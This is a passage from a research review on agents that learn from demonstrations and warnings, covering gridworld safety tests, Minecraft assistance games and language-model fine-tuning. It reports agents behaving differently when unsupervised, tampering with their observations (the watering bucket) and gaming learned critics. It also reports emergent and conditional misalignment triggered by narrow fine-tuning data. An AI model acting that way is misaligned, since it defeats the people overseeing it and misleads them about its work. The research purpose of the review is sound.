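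Seeing the wrong route adds nothing for a learner that runs IRL perfectly, because the correct route already implies that no alternative is better. But it may help a person who hasn't thought of that alternative, just as a warning helps when it names a danger.

The results don't show whether it does. The third group did no better than the others on an immediate test or on a second test a day or more later. Both groups that gave explanations improved slightly between the tests, while the group that only predicted got slightly worse, but these differences weren't significant. Only 30 people came back for the second test, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. People who mostly explained their predictions in terms of rewards and penalties tended to do better than people who copied earlier routes. This supports the assumption that people can learn by something like IRL, but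 the groups were very small.

### Parenting and gradual independence

A learner could ask about danger before it acts and need less supervision as it improves. *PARENTING* (Frye and Feige, 2019) combines these ideas in a four-part algorithm.

The first is *guidance*. Before each step, the agent asks the parent for guidance with probability $p^f$, where $f$ is the number of times it has already asked in the same surroundings, so it asks less often as they become familiar. The probability falls to one in eight after three questions if $p = 0.5$, but is still about 90% after ten if $p = 0.99$. When the agent asks, it offers two possible actions, and the parent can choose one, accept either or reject both.

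The second part is *preferences*. The agent records short clips of its behaviour and asks the parent to compare them later. The third is *direct policy learning*, in which the agent treats its policy as a prediction of what the parent prefers. If it is choosing between actions $a$ and $b$, the predicted chance that the parent prefers $a$ is

$$\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s) + \pi(b \mid s)}.$$

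Training makes these predictions match the parent's answers. The agent never builds a reward function, so it doesn't test dangerous actions in search of a higher score.

Frye and Feige tested the algorithm in gridworlds designed to study safety problems. In one, the agent had to reach a goal without falling into water. The table shows averages over 1,000 trials, up to the point where the agent had learned the best policy.

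| Method | Deaths | Questions before acting | Questions about clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trial and error | 2,300 | None | None |
| Preferences without guidance | 47 | None | 51 |
| Parenting, $p = 0.5$ | 15 | 25 | 6 |
| Parenting, $p = 0.99$ | 0.6 | 49 | 0 |

The second and fourth methods used about the same number of questions, but asking before the agent acted instead of afterwards reduced deaths from 47 to less than one.

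In another grid, the agent could press a button to remove the risk of an interruption. In a third, it could take a shortcut that brought a punishment only when a supervisor was present. After 50 questions, the agent never pressed the button or took the shortcut in 100 trials on each grid. In the shortcut grid, however, removing the supervisor made the agent walk into a wall in four trials.

An agent that only copies the parent's preferences for single steps can't plan far ahead. The fourth part, *maturation*, deals with this by gradually making the clips longer. Frye and Feige assume that the parent judges a clip by the reward collected in it plus what the parent could earn by taking over at the end. At first, the agent learns the best single step on this basis. It then learns the best first step of a two-step clip, using what it has already learned for the second, and so on. If $V_T(s)$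 is the value of a state for clips of length $T$, then

$$V_T(s) = \max_a\big[r + V_{T-1}(s')\big],$$

starting from the value of the parent's own policy. With perfect feedback, the agent gets closer to the best possible policy as the clips grow longer.

They tested this in a garden where the agent had to water dry plants. It could also step into a bucket that made the whole garden look watered. The parent itself walked clockwise round the garden, which watered about two plants in ten steps, but it could still recognise that an anticlockwise step was better when it reached a dry plant sooner. After 1,000 questions at each clip length from one to four, the agent performed close to the best possible level. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning watered more than five plants, but only after the researchers removed the bucket.

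What the agent learned also carried over to new grids. In a task where it had to move a box without getting the box stuck in a corner, the agent needed to ask fewer questions in ten new grids after training in 20 or 40 others.

The "parent" in all these tests was a computer program that knew the true reward, calculated the value of each clip exactly and never missed a danger. Ho and colleagues' participants often rewarded steps that led away from the house, and a parent who did the same could teach the agent to wander along a safe path. Guidance also has a weakness that better answers wouldn't fix, because the agent judges how familiar its surroundings are from the four tiles next to it. It may not ask before walking into a danger that depends on something further away.

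## From small gridworlds to larger environments and real people

Most of the results so far come from worlds small enough for a laptop to search completely. The coloured grid has eight possible reward functions, and the garden has two. Worlds like these make a learner's task easier in five ways:

- The learner starts with a short list of candidate rewards, and the true one is on it.
- It knows how every action changes the world.
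- It sees the same features as the teacher, such as the colours of the tiles.
- It can compute its beliefs exactly.
- A simple rule, usually Boltzmann rationality, describes how the teacher acts.

A robot in a real kitchen can't count on any of these. Experiments in larger worlds and with people have dropped some of them, usually one or two at a time.

### What a safety test on a grid can show

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built a set of grids, none larger than ten tiles by ten, to illustrate eight safety problems. Frye and Feige's parenting experiments used versions of several of these grids. Each grid has a reward function that the agent sees and a hidden *performance function* that scores how well the agent does what the designers want. In one grid, the shortest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where the agent can never get it out. The visible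 reward function doesn't penalize this, but the performance function subtracts 10 points.

Two standard learning algorithms collected plenty of visible reward but scored badly on performance. They ignored whether they could move the box back, and they took a forbidden short cut whenever the supervisor was away. These failures were expected, since the algorithms had no information about the performance function. Their failure in the lava grid is more worrying, because there the visible reward included everything the designers wanted. After a million training steps, the researchers moved the edges of the lava by one tile. Both algorithms then averaged worse than −70 points, and some agents ran straight at the lava.

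Leike and colleagues describe the grids as minimal safety checks. An algorithm that behaves unsafely in such a simple world will probably do so in a complicated one, but passing the tests doesn't prove that an algorithm is safe. They also say a solution has to generalise. An agent trained on the hidden performance function of one grid wouldn't count as progress, and a human teacher may give feedback only outside the grid used for evaluation.

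By that standard, EPO-Safe is less successful than its scores suggest. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* reports that agents usually found safe routes in five of these grids within one or two rounds of warnings. But the warnings came from the hidden performance function, and the researchers scored the agents in the same grids where the agents received the warnings. Agents could learn sensible rules for a familiar grid from one-bit warnings and still not recognise the same danger in a new one.

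Leike and colleagues left reward learning out of the suite because it was harder to express as a gridworld, so even a perfect score would be little evidence that an agent can learn from a teacher. They also called for tests in three-dimensional worlds with physics. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes one later benchmark of this kind, Safety Gym, in which simulated robots must reach a goal without crashing into unsafe areas.

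### More goals than anyone could list

Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, and the running example of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac still has two. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built a game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, set in a version of the building game Minecraft. A human has the blueprint of a house, and an assistant tries to help without seeing it. The world has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each of which can hold air or one of nine kinds of block. Both players can move, place blocks and break them. They share a reward, gaining 1 point for each correct change and losing 1 for each wrong one.

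The researchers first trained the assistant with PPO, a standard algorithm that makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected. Agents trained with PPO easily learned to build houses from a visible blueprint, but the assistant built almost nothing when it had to guess which house to build.

To see why, suppose an untrained assistant has a 30% chance of choosing the right block. Each attempt then earns $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$ points on average, while doing nothing earns 0. The algorithm therefore learns to stop building before it has learned to predict what the human wants. The shared reward makes this worse because it also changes with the human's moves. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for its own moves and giving it extra training in placing correct blocks, but it still built only 7% of the house. They warn that rewarding the assistant only for its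 own moves could be dangerous, since it might earn more by stopping the human from building and doing the work itself.

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from planning. A neural network looks at the game so far and predicts which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next. A search procedure adapted from the chess and Go program AlphaZero then tries out possible moves, using the expected reward

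$$\hat R = \sum_{\theta} R(s, a_H, a_R; \theta)\,\hat p(\theta \mid h),$$

where $\theta$ is a possible house and $h$ is the history of the game. If the network is 80% sure of a block, placing it is worth $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$ points, so the assistant has a reason to act. If it is 30% sure, it does better to wait. Meanwhile its predictions can keep improving, because the network can learn from the human's moves even when the assistant does nothing.

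The sum covers too many houses to list, but the reward adds up block by block, so the network needs only a probability for each of ten possible contents at each of 1,100 positions, or about 11,000 numbers. A reward that depended on the whole house, such as whether the roof keeps out the rain, would not split up so easily.

The researchers tested the assistants on new houses, with a simulated human trained to imitate real players.

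| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| PPO with the changes to its training | 74.1% | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27% |

AssistanceZero did just as well when the researchers turned off the search after training, so its advantage didn't come from extra computation during the game. A version without memory built essentially nothing.

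### Sixteen players and their assistants

Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the assistant with 16 people. Each participant built the same house five times, first for practice and then under four conditions in varying order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with a program trained to imitate a human helper, and with an experienced human player. The participants didn't know which assistant they had. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the imitating program's helpfulness at 1.7, AssistanceZero at 3.1 and the human expert at 4.0.

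People also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone, although the test was one-sided at the 5% level and the sample was small. Several of the assistant's behaviours impressed them, especially its response to corrections. When it had built a wall too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. Breaking a block worked like a warning, and the assistant had to infer how broadly it applied.

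The game is still much simpler than a household. Players had a fixed blueprint, so they never had to work out what they wanted. Both sides saw the same blocks, and the planner had the rules of the world. The researchers also trained the network on games in which they knew the correct house, but nobody has a similar set of correct answers for what a family wants from its robot. The game also has no real hazards, because a wrong block loses one point and either player can remove it.

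*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) replaces blueprints with goals in ordinary language. Its assistant can ask questions, and its model of the user differs from the user it is tested with. This is more realistic than giving the assistant a perfect model of the user, although a language model still simulates the user.

### Which human the assistant expects

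The Minecraft assistant learned by playing with a simulated human, so its training depended on how that human behaved. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the human. Some maximised reward, some imitated recordings of five people playing 18 games, and some combined imitation with planning. The table shows how quickly three of the models built a house alone.

| Player | Completed after 5 minutes | Completed after 20 minutes |
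|---|---|---|
| Real people | 42% | 95% |
| Noisy reward-maximiser | 96% | 100% |
| Imitation | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation with planning | 44% | 91% |

The noisy reward-maximiser, which is close to a Boltzmann-rational human, built far too fast and predicted people's moves badly. The imitator predicted moves best but built too slowly, probably because small mistakes accumulated. The researchers then tested each assistant with all eight simulated humans. Assistants trained with reward-maximisers did worst, and those trained with a mixture of imitation and planning did best.

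The size of the benefit also depends on whom the assistant helps. With the simulated human in the first table, AssistanceZero raised completion by nine percentage points. With a simulated human that combined imitation and planning, it raised completion only from 90.0% to 92.6%, but cut the human's actions from 245 to 179. The real players worked only with the assistant trained with this better human model, so it is unknown how badly an assistant trained with the wrong model would have done with them.

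### Robots that teach robots

In Minecraft, people were trying to build a house rather than to teach. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) studies deliberate teaching with two simulated robot arms, three coloured blocks and 35 goals. Each goal specifies which blocks should be close together and which should be on top of others. Suppose red and green are side by side, blue is further away, and the teacher wants blue next to green. Moving green over to blue makes the goal clearer than moving blue over to the other two, which would leave the learner unsure whether blue belongs near green or near red.

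The pedagogic teacher learned this behaviour by trial and error. Besides its reward for reaching goals, it earned a bonus whenever it could work out from its own movements which goal it had been pursuing. In 500 situations where one demonstration could serve two goals, an ordinary teacher gave an ambiguous demonstration 64% of the time, compared with 9% for the pedagogic teacher.

Every learner inferred the teacher's goal by considering how likely it would itself have been to make the same movements for each goal. The "pragmatic" learner also earned a bonus for recognising its own goals. "Pragmatic" has a different meaning here than in earlier sections, since this learner did not assume that its teacher was pedagogic. The table gives the rate at which each learner inferred the right goal, multiplied by the rate at which it could reach the goals.

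| Who earned the bonus | 100 demonstrations per goal | 1,000 demonstrations per goal |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Teacher only | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Learner only | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Both | 0.62 | 0.82 |

With few demonstrations, improving the learner helped more than improving the teacher. This looks like the reverse of Milli and Dragan's ranking, in which a pragmatic learner with a literal teacher does no better than a literal learner with a pedagogic teacher. But their pragmatic learner goes wrong because it assumes the demonstrations were chosen to teach it, and the learner here doesn't assume that.

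A person would hardly have the patience to give even these "few" demonstrations. No pair mastered all 35 goals with fewer than 100 demonstrations per goal, or 3,500 in total. The teacher also told the learner whether each guess was right, and the two robots had the same bodies, actions and list of goals. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues leave giving each robot a model of the other to future work.

### Unknown rules and unseen features

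The block-stacking learner wasn't given the rules of its world, but it could practise in a simulator for as long as it needed. Unlimited practice isn't possible if a mistake destroys the robot. EPO-Safe gives some idea of how much a learner needs to know before a warning becomes useful. Its agents received descriptions of how their grids worked, but not of what was dangerous. When the researchers cut these descriptions to a minimum, the agents couldn't think of other routes, so the danger signals became uninformative.

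The larger experiments still mostly assume shared features. Both robots in the block-stacking task received a ready-made list of which blocks were close together or stacked, and both Minecraft players saw the same grid. The clearest evidence about mismatched features still comes from small worlds, for example from Haug and colleagues' learners, which lacked some features, and Alice's robot, which had no feature for lava.

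Frye and Feige's watering task comes from one of Leike and colleagues' grids. Its bucket creates a more awkward mismatch, because only the designer can see that the plants are still dry. Leike and colleagues suggest that an agent could learn the right reward from people, but warn that tampering with its own observations could remain a problem even after enough training.

### Approximate inference and learned biases

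No computer can apply Bayes' rule separately to $10^{400}$ houses, so large problems need approximations. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) measured what one such approximation loses. The learner was meant to discover from data how a demonstrator plans, including any biases, and use this to infer rewards. The worlds were still 14-by-14 grids, and the demonstrators were simulated. An overconfident demonstrator, for example, underestimated the chance of slipping into danger.

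In one version, a neural network learned to plan like the demonstrator from 7,000 examples with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. The table compares this method with an exact planner designed for an optimal demonstrator. Each score is the share of the best possible reward that an agent would earn by acting on the rewards each method inferred.

| Demonstrator | Exact planner | Learned planner |
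|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 98.1% | 86.9% |
| Overconfident | 97.5% | 82.1% |
| Short-sighted | 87.5% | 81.0% |
| Boltzmann-rational | 8.7% | 91.4% |
| Average of all 12 types | 71.9% | 89.5% |

The exact planner performed well despite the systematic biases, even though it didn't model them, but random mistakes ruined its inferences. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximate planning outweighs the benefit of learning biases. That holds for the first three rows, but the learned planner did better across all the demonstrators, so its value depends on how often people make random mistakes and whether an exact method allows for them.

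A second version had no examples with known rewards. It earned 86% on average if its network started out imitating an optimal planner, but only about 3% if it started from scratch. We would expect this from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because only the first network began with an assumption about how well people pursue their goals.

The block-stacking experiments also compared two ways to infer a goal. With 100 demonstrations per goal, the learner identified 69% of the pedagogic teacher's goals by comparing goals one by one, while a separate neural network trained to name the goal identified 46%. With 1,000 demonstrations per goal, the two methods identified 85% and 82%. The first method needs a finite list of goals, so the network may be the only practical choice in a large enough world.

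### Small errors in the model of a person

A model of a person will always be somewhat wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how much these errors affect the inferred reward. They first proved a discouraging theorem about worlds with continuous actions, such as steering angles. For any model and any set of demonstrations, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong.

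The construction makes this person unusual only at the exact actions in the data. If one recorded steering angle was 31.7 degrees, the person might have an odd preference for angles very close to 31.7. Such narrow quirks barely change their overall behaviour, but every action in the learner's data reflects one. Real people are unlikely to have quirks at exactly the actions a learner happened to record.

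Their second theorem rules out such cases. It assumes, roughly, that making an option more rewarding never makes a person less inclined to choose it over the others. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi)\big],$$

where $\theta^*$ lists the true reward parameters and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones. The right-hand side measures how far the learner's model $\tilde\pi$ is from the person's real behaviour $\pi^*$, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The constant $c$ is larger when behaviour responds more sharply to the reward. Halving the error in the model therefore halves the bound on the squared error in the reward.

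Skalse and Abate proved that even a tiny mistake about the discount rate can be disastrous, whereas Hong and colleagues show that the effect of such a mistake is bounded. The two results are compatible because Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the behaviour, which removes the ambiguity behind Skalse and Abate's result. However, the bound can be too loose to be reassuring. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount rates of 0.9 and 0.89, it allows a divergence of about 7.3, at which a model would typically give a person's actions less than a thousandth of their true probability.

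The experiments are more reassuring. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the learner had to infer the horizontal position of the landing pad from how people flew. The ten participants tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate these flights and used it in place of a real person. They gave the learner a range of models of this simulated person, from a nearly perfect pilot to an exact copy of the program. The closer the model was to the program, the more accurate the inferred position became, and no small error in the model led to a large error in the position. But the learner had to infer only one number, and an exact model of a real person won't be available.

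A teacher's mistakes can also help a learner that understands them. Chan, Critch and Dragan's *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards and a dangerous hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their behaviour doesn't show which is larger. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one. A learner that knows this person is optimistic can therefore learn more from them than from the rational one.

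### People who teach robots

Unlike simulated teachers, people can drop things or get tired of using a joystick. In *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026), eight people taught a robot arm by guiding it by hand, with a joystick or through gestures. About 4% of their demonstrations were unsafe, meaning the robot could have damaged itself or the task board by repeating them. A learner that treats every demonstration as a good example would copy the unsafe ones too.

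People also revise their lessons as they go. In *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks (ST)²* (2025), 16 people, 14 of them new to teaching by demonstration, taught a robot long tasks. They could let the robot carry out what it had learned up to a chosen point and then demonstrate the rest. One participant tried to resume from a late point, but the robot strayed too far from the expected path, so the participant resumed from a much earlier point.

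Training can make people better teachers. *Training People to Reward Robots* reports that guidance based on machine teaching improved robot learning by 89% on the skill novices had practised, and by 70% on skills they hadn't seen, with only eight demonstrations. These gains look much larger than those from the brief advice in Cakmak and Lopes's experiment, though the experiments used different tasks and measures.

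*Training Humans to Teach Robots* (2026) identified which demonstrations worked best for a particular robot and used visual cues to help novices practise giving them. The novices' demonstrations remained better after the cues were removed, and the benefit extended to new tasks two months later. The study used one robot, objects on a table and ten people per group. It measured whether the robot could do the task, which is easier to check than whether it had understood what the person wanted.

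Most such studies take place in a laboratory with a robotics researcher in the room. In *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment*, Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues (2026) studied what obstacles care providers face when teaching a robot. The care providers taught it in a home over several visits, without live feedback from an expert.

Written warnings seem to work best when the danger is easy to put into words. In *Language and Experience* (2025), written advice helped both people and a computational model learn games where the main dangers were memorable and simple to describe. Overall, the model learned better from advice written by another model than from advice written by people, partly because the models wrote more complete messages.

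### Which results have carried over

Assistance games have scaled up the most, from a few goals to too many to list, and the resulting assistant helped real players. Choosing demonstrations to teach still works when agents have to learn their own policies, at least in simulation. Boltzmann rationality scaled poorly, since it produced some of the worst assistants in Minecraft. Learning a demonstrator's biases from data has had mixed results even in gridworlds.

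Mutual reasoning between teacher and learner remains largely untested at this scale. Laidlaw and colleagues trained their assistant to respond to a fixed model of the human, and the robots used by Caselles-Dupré and colleagues had no model of each other. Neither experiment tested the equilibrium that Fisac and colleagues describe, in which each side anticipates the other.

Neither of these larger worlds has hazards that only the teacher can recognise, so the evidence on unreliable warnings still comes from small gridworlds. When EPO-Safe's agents received false alarms on half of all safe steps, their performance fell by 15% on average, and by 59% in the grid with the absent supervisor. EPO-Safe didn't test teachers who fail to warn, a mistake it predicts would be more harmful.

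## Demonstrations and warnings in the training of language models

A language model writes by predicting the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. In the terms of the earlier sections, the state is the text so far, each token is an action, and the next state is the same text with that token added. Developers first train the model on a huge collection of text, which teaches it to continue almost anything. They then use *supervised fine-tuning* to teach it how an assistant should answer. People or other models write example answers, and training makes those answers more probable. If $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the example answer to a question $x$, training maximises

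$$\sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. Each example answer is a demonstration. Disapproval usually comes later, when developers collect pairs of answers to the same question and mark which one they prefer. A rejected answer is a weak kind of warning, because it may only be worse than the other one.

Fine-tuning trains a language model to copy the behaviour in its examples. If nine out of ten example answers give visitors a route along the pavement and the tenth gives one across the grass, the model learns to give roughly the same mix. Unlike the robot in the garden, it doesn't calculate a probability that the grass is forbidden, and unlike the Minecraft assistant, it doesn't keep a separate prediction of the goal.

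The objective also has no term for why somebody wrote an answer. A pragmatic learner would need a model of how teachers choose examples, such as Ho and colleagues' formula. In fine-tuning, an answer that a teacher chose carefully has the same effect as an identical one from an internet forum.

Copying also has a practical weakness. During fine-tuning, the model continues the expert's text, but when it answers a question, it continues its own. After an early mistake, it may be in a situation that no expert demonstrated.

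### Recovering a reward from example answers

Fine-tuning doesn't infer an explicit reward, but a fine-tuned model may contain an implicit one. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that fine-tuning is a special case of inverse Q-learning, a form of IRL that searches for Q-values instead of rewards. A language model gives every possible next token a score and turns the scores into probabilities by the Boltzmann rule. If the scores are Q-values and the temperature is 1, the log-probability of a token is $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where $V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$ is the value of the text so far. Without discounting, the reward for the token is $Q(s,a) - V(s')$, so

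$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - V(s').$$

The last two terms are potential shaping. This is Cao and colleagues' formula for the rewards that fit a policy, with the temperature and the discount factor both set to 1. The log-probabilities are therefore one of many reward functions that explain the example answers, and the proof doesn't show that they represent what the writers wanted.

Log-probabilities also work badly as a reward. They are never above zero, so every extra token lowers the total and the model learns to write short answers. Li and colleagues instead reward each token by the difference between its log-probability after fine-tuning and its log-probability halfway through. A token whose probability rose from 0.4 to 0.6 gets a reward of $\log 1.5 \approx 0.41$, and one whose probability fell from 0.2 to 0.1 gets $-0.69$. When they changed a factor of 1.2 to 2.2 in an arithmetic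 problem about overtime pay, the wrong digit received a low reward and most of the other tokens' rewards barely changed.

They then trained four fine-tuned models further on this reward. With GPT-4o as the judge, the new versions had win rates of 55% to 67% against the fine-tuned ones. Without the comparison to the halfway point, the win rates were 40% to 51%. The improvement therefore depends on both the experts' behaviour and a record of how training went.

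*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) turns inverse reinforcement learning into a contest between a model and a critic, with the same network in both roles. The model answers a question, and the critic compares this answer with an expert's and must either pick out the expert's or call a tie. The model earns a reward for fooling the critic, so the critic's judgement serves as the learned reward function.

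The table compares this method with fine-tuning and with training in which a program checks the answers. The puzzle is to make 24 from four numbers. The poetry figure shows how often GPT-5 chose the model's poem over the expert's.

| Task | Fine-tuning | Learned critic | Checking program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number puzzle | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| Mathematics | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

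A critic trained only to tell the expert's reasoning from the model's may learn to recognise the expert's style instead of good reasoning. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to prevent this. They count the model's own reasoning as good if it reaches the expert's final answer, and they add expert reasoning with deliberate errors to the bad examples. Their method beat fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and test. This count somewhat favours their method, because it uses the best of three versions of the reward for each combination.

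The choice of version mattered a lot. On school mathematics problems, one model scored 70.1% after fine-tuning. It scored 85.8% when the critic judged only the end of each answer, but 38.4% when it judged every token. With denser rewards, the model sometimes learned to earn more reward from the critic without any lasting gain in accuracy.

An explicit reward has the advantage of being reusable. When Fanconi and colleagues generated 16 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward, accuracy improved in 26 of 27 settings. Rewards learned on one test also helped to choose among another model's answers on different tests, the kind of transfer that first made learning a reward attractive. *rePIRL* (2026) also learns rewards for individual tokens from expert answers.

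All of these methods treat the expert as a literal teacher who simply answers the question. This assumption is reasonable for a collection of good answers, but not for a textbook that prints bad code to show students what to avoid.

### Warnings inside the training data

In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) tested what a model learns from such a textbook. He fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a model with about three billion parameters, on several datasets, each mixed with clean code. He then asked for programs that could easily contain a security flaw, such as database queries and logins.

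| Training data | Outputs with the flaws |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 16.7% |
| Flawed code presented as correct | 83.3% |
| Flawed code with warnings such as "do not use" | 76.7% |
| Prose about the flaws, without code | 33.3% |
| Stories and news that mention the flaws | 23.3% |
| Secure code only | 10.0% |

Enkhbayar attributes this to the model learning which text tends to follow which. In the training data, flawed code follows "do not use", so the model learned to write both. Every output from the model trained on warnings also contained the warning label. This is slightly better than flawed code without a label, since the user can see the warning, but the user had asked for code that works. A learner that applied the hit-rate model of warnings would have treated the label as evidence of a hazard, whereas this model learned it only as text to predict.

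The comparison with no fine-tuning is convincing, because a rise from 16.7% to 76.7% is far too large to be chance. The claim that warnings make no difference is much weaker. All the rates are multiples of 1/30, which suggests about 30 outputs per condition, so the two highest rates would be 25 and 23 outputs. With samples that small, the data are compatible with anything from warnings lowering the rate by roughly 27 percentage points to raising it by roughly 14. The difference isn't statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the two conditions are equal. The effect of prose is also uncertain, since 10 flawed outputs against 5 could easily be chance.

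Enkhbayar also examined another small model, Gemma-2-2B. An internal feature associated with running code was about equally active when the model wrote flawed code with and without warnings, and much less active when it wrote secure code. He concludes that the model doesn't distinguish describing a flaw from committing it. But the model was writing flawed code in both cases, so one would expect similar activity even from a model that understood the warnings.

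His attempts to correct the model with instructions are hard to interpret. Telling it to write secure code had no effect, while telling it that its training might be compromised eliminated the flaws, which suggests it could still recognise them. However, the paper gives a starting rate of 7% for one of the other instructions, which is hard to reconcile with 76.7%. The study has a single author and tested only small models on one kind of task, so larger models may well behave differently.

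### Prompts that explain a bad example

Developers can also put the explanation in the prompt before the example answer. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that were all in Spanish and capital letters. They added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts and removed it for the test. The model then answered in English, but often still in capitals.

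A Bayesian learner would do something similar. If someone speaks Spanish because they were told to, that gives no evidence about which language they would choose. Tan and colleagues instead explain the effect by how training works. The instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behavior.

They also applied the method to *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on insecure code starts to behave badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by giving dangerous medical advice. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced this. An instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code also worked, but a similarly worded one that didn't mention them failed, so the content of the instruction mattered. In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar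 and colleagues (2025) found in four settings that models learned less of a bad behaviour when the training prompts asked for it.

This result is closer to Enkhbayar's than it may seem, because Tan and colleagues' models still wrote insecure code after the instruction was removed. The instruction limited what else the models learned from the bad examples, but it didn't stop them from learning to write insecure code, possibly because it described malice in general.

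Some of the broader misbehaviour may also be hidden rather than gone. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that models trained in this way behaved well on standard tests but could misbehave when the prompt resembled the one used in training, even if its meaning was the opposite. The effect was weaker but still present when the models trained on answers they had written themselves or on examples that included reasoning.

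Another of their experiments shows that the trigger for misaligned answers can be narrow. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. When a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user said they were bored on a road trip.

### Negation in a prompt

The warnings discussed so far were part of the training, so they changed the model itself. A warning in a user's prompt does not change the model, but it can affect its answer. A model could respond well to warnings in prompts and still learn bad habits from labelled examples in training, or the reverse.

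Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, tested eight recent models on pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model answered the first question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated question 37% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. The two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, did so 40% and 52% of the time. The negated questions are odd, and a reader might take the "not" for a mistake, so these rates probably don't apply directly to an ordinary warning such as "don't use this library".

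One would expect a model that is sure of the capital to find it easier to name some other city. Instead, models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident in it. By tracing and altering the models' internal activity, Yoon and colleagues found that negation does three things:

- It weakens the components that retrieve the original answer.
- It strengthens components that favour the right kind of answer, such as the name of a city.
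- It activates others that push for a favourite of that kind, such as Paris.

The model therefore handles negation by suppressing the original answer and promoting a default one, rather than by working out which answer to exclude. This fails when the original answer has too much support or is itself the default. In one model, a component that retrieves answers reduced its attention to the relevant word from 36% to 9% when negation succeeded, but only from 38% to 17% when it failed.

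### Giving bad examples a negative effect

Developers can try to fix such failures by training the model to avoid bad answers, since training on good answers alone may not make the bad ones less likely. Suppose a model asked for the way across the garden recommends the pavement with probability 0.3 and the grass with probability 0.3, and gives other replies the rest of the time. Fine-tuning on good answers could raise the probability of the pavement to 0.6 by making only the other replies less likely, leaving the grass at 0.3.

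Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, found a similar pattern with multiple-choice science questions. Training on correct answers made those answers more likely but hardly reduced the probability of plausible wrong ones.

*Unlikelihood training* penalises a bad answer by adding $-\log(1-p)$ to the loss, where $p$ is the answer's probability. Lowering $p$ from 0.3 to 0.02 cuts this penalty from 0.36 to 0.02. The penalty is the same whichever other answers become more likely.

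*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses pairs. If $y^+$ is the preferred answer, $y^-$ the rejected one and $\pi_0$ the model before this training, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right]\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to the difference, and we set it to 1. Before training, both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Suppose training raises the probability of the pavement answer to 0.6 and lowers that of the grass answer to 0.06. The ratios are then 2 and 0.2, the bracket is $\log 10 \approx 2.3$, and the loss is about 0.10. But the loss is the same if the probabilities fall to 0.2 for pavement and 0.02 for grass, because the first ratio is still ten times the second. The model would then say something else 78% of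 the time. The loss now penalizes the rejected answer, but it can decrease even when the preferred answer also becomes less likely.

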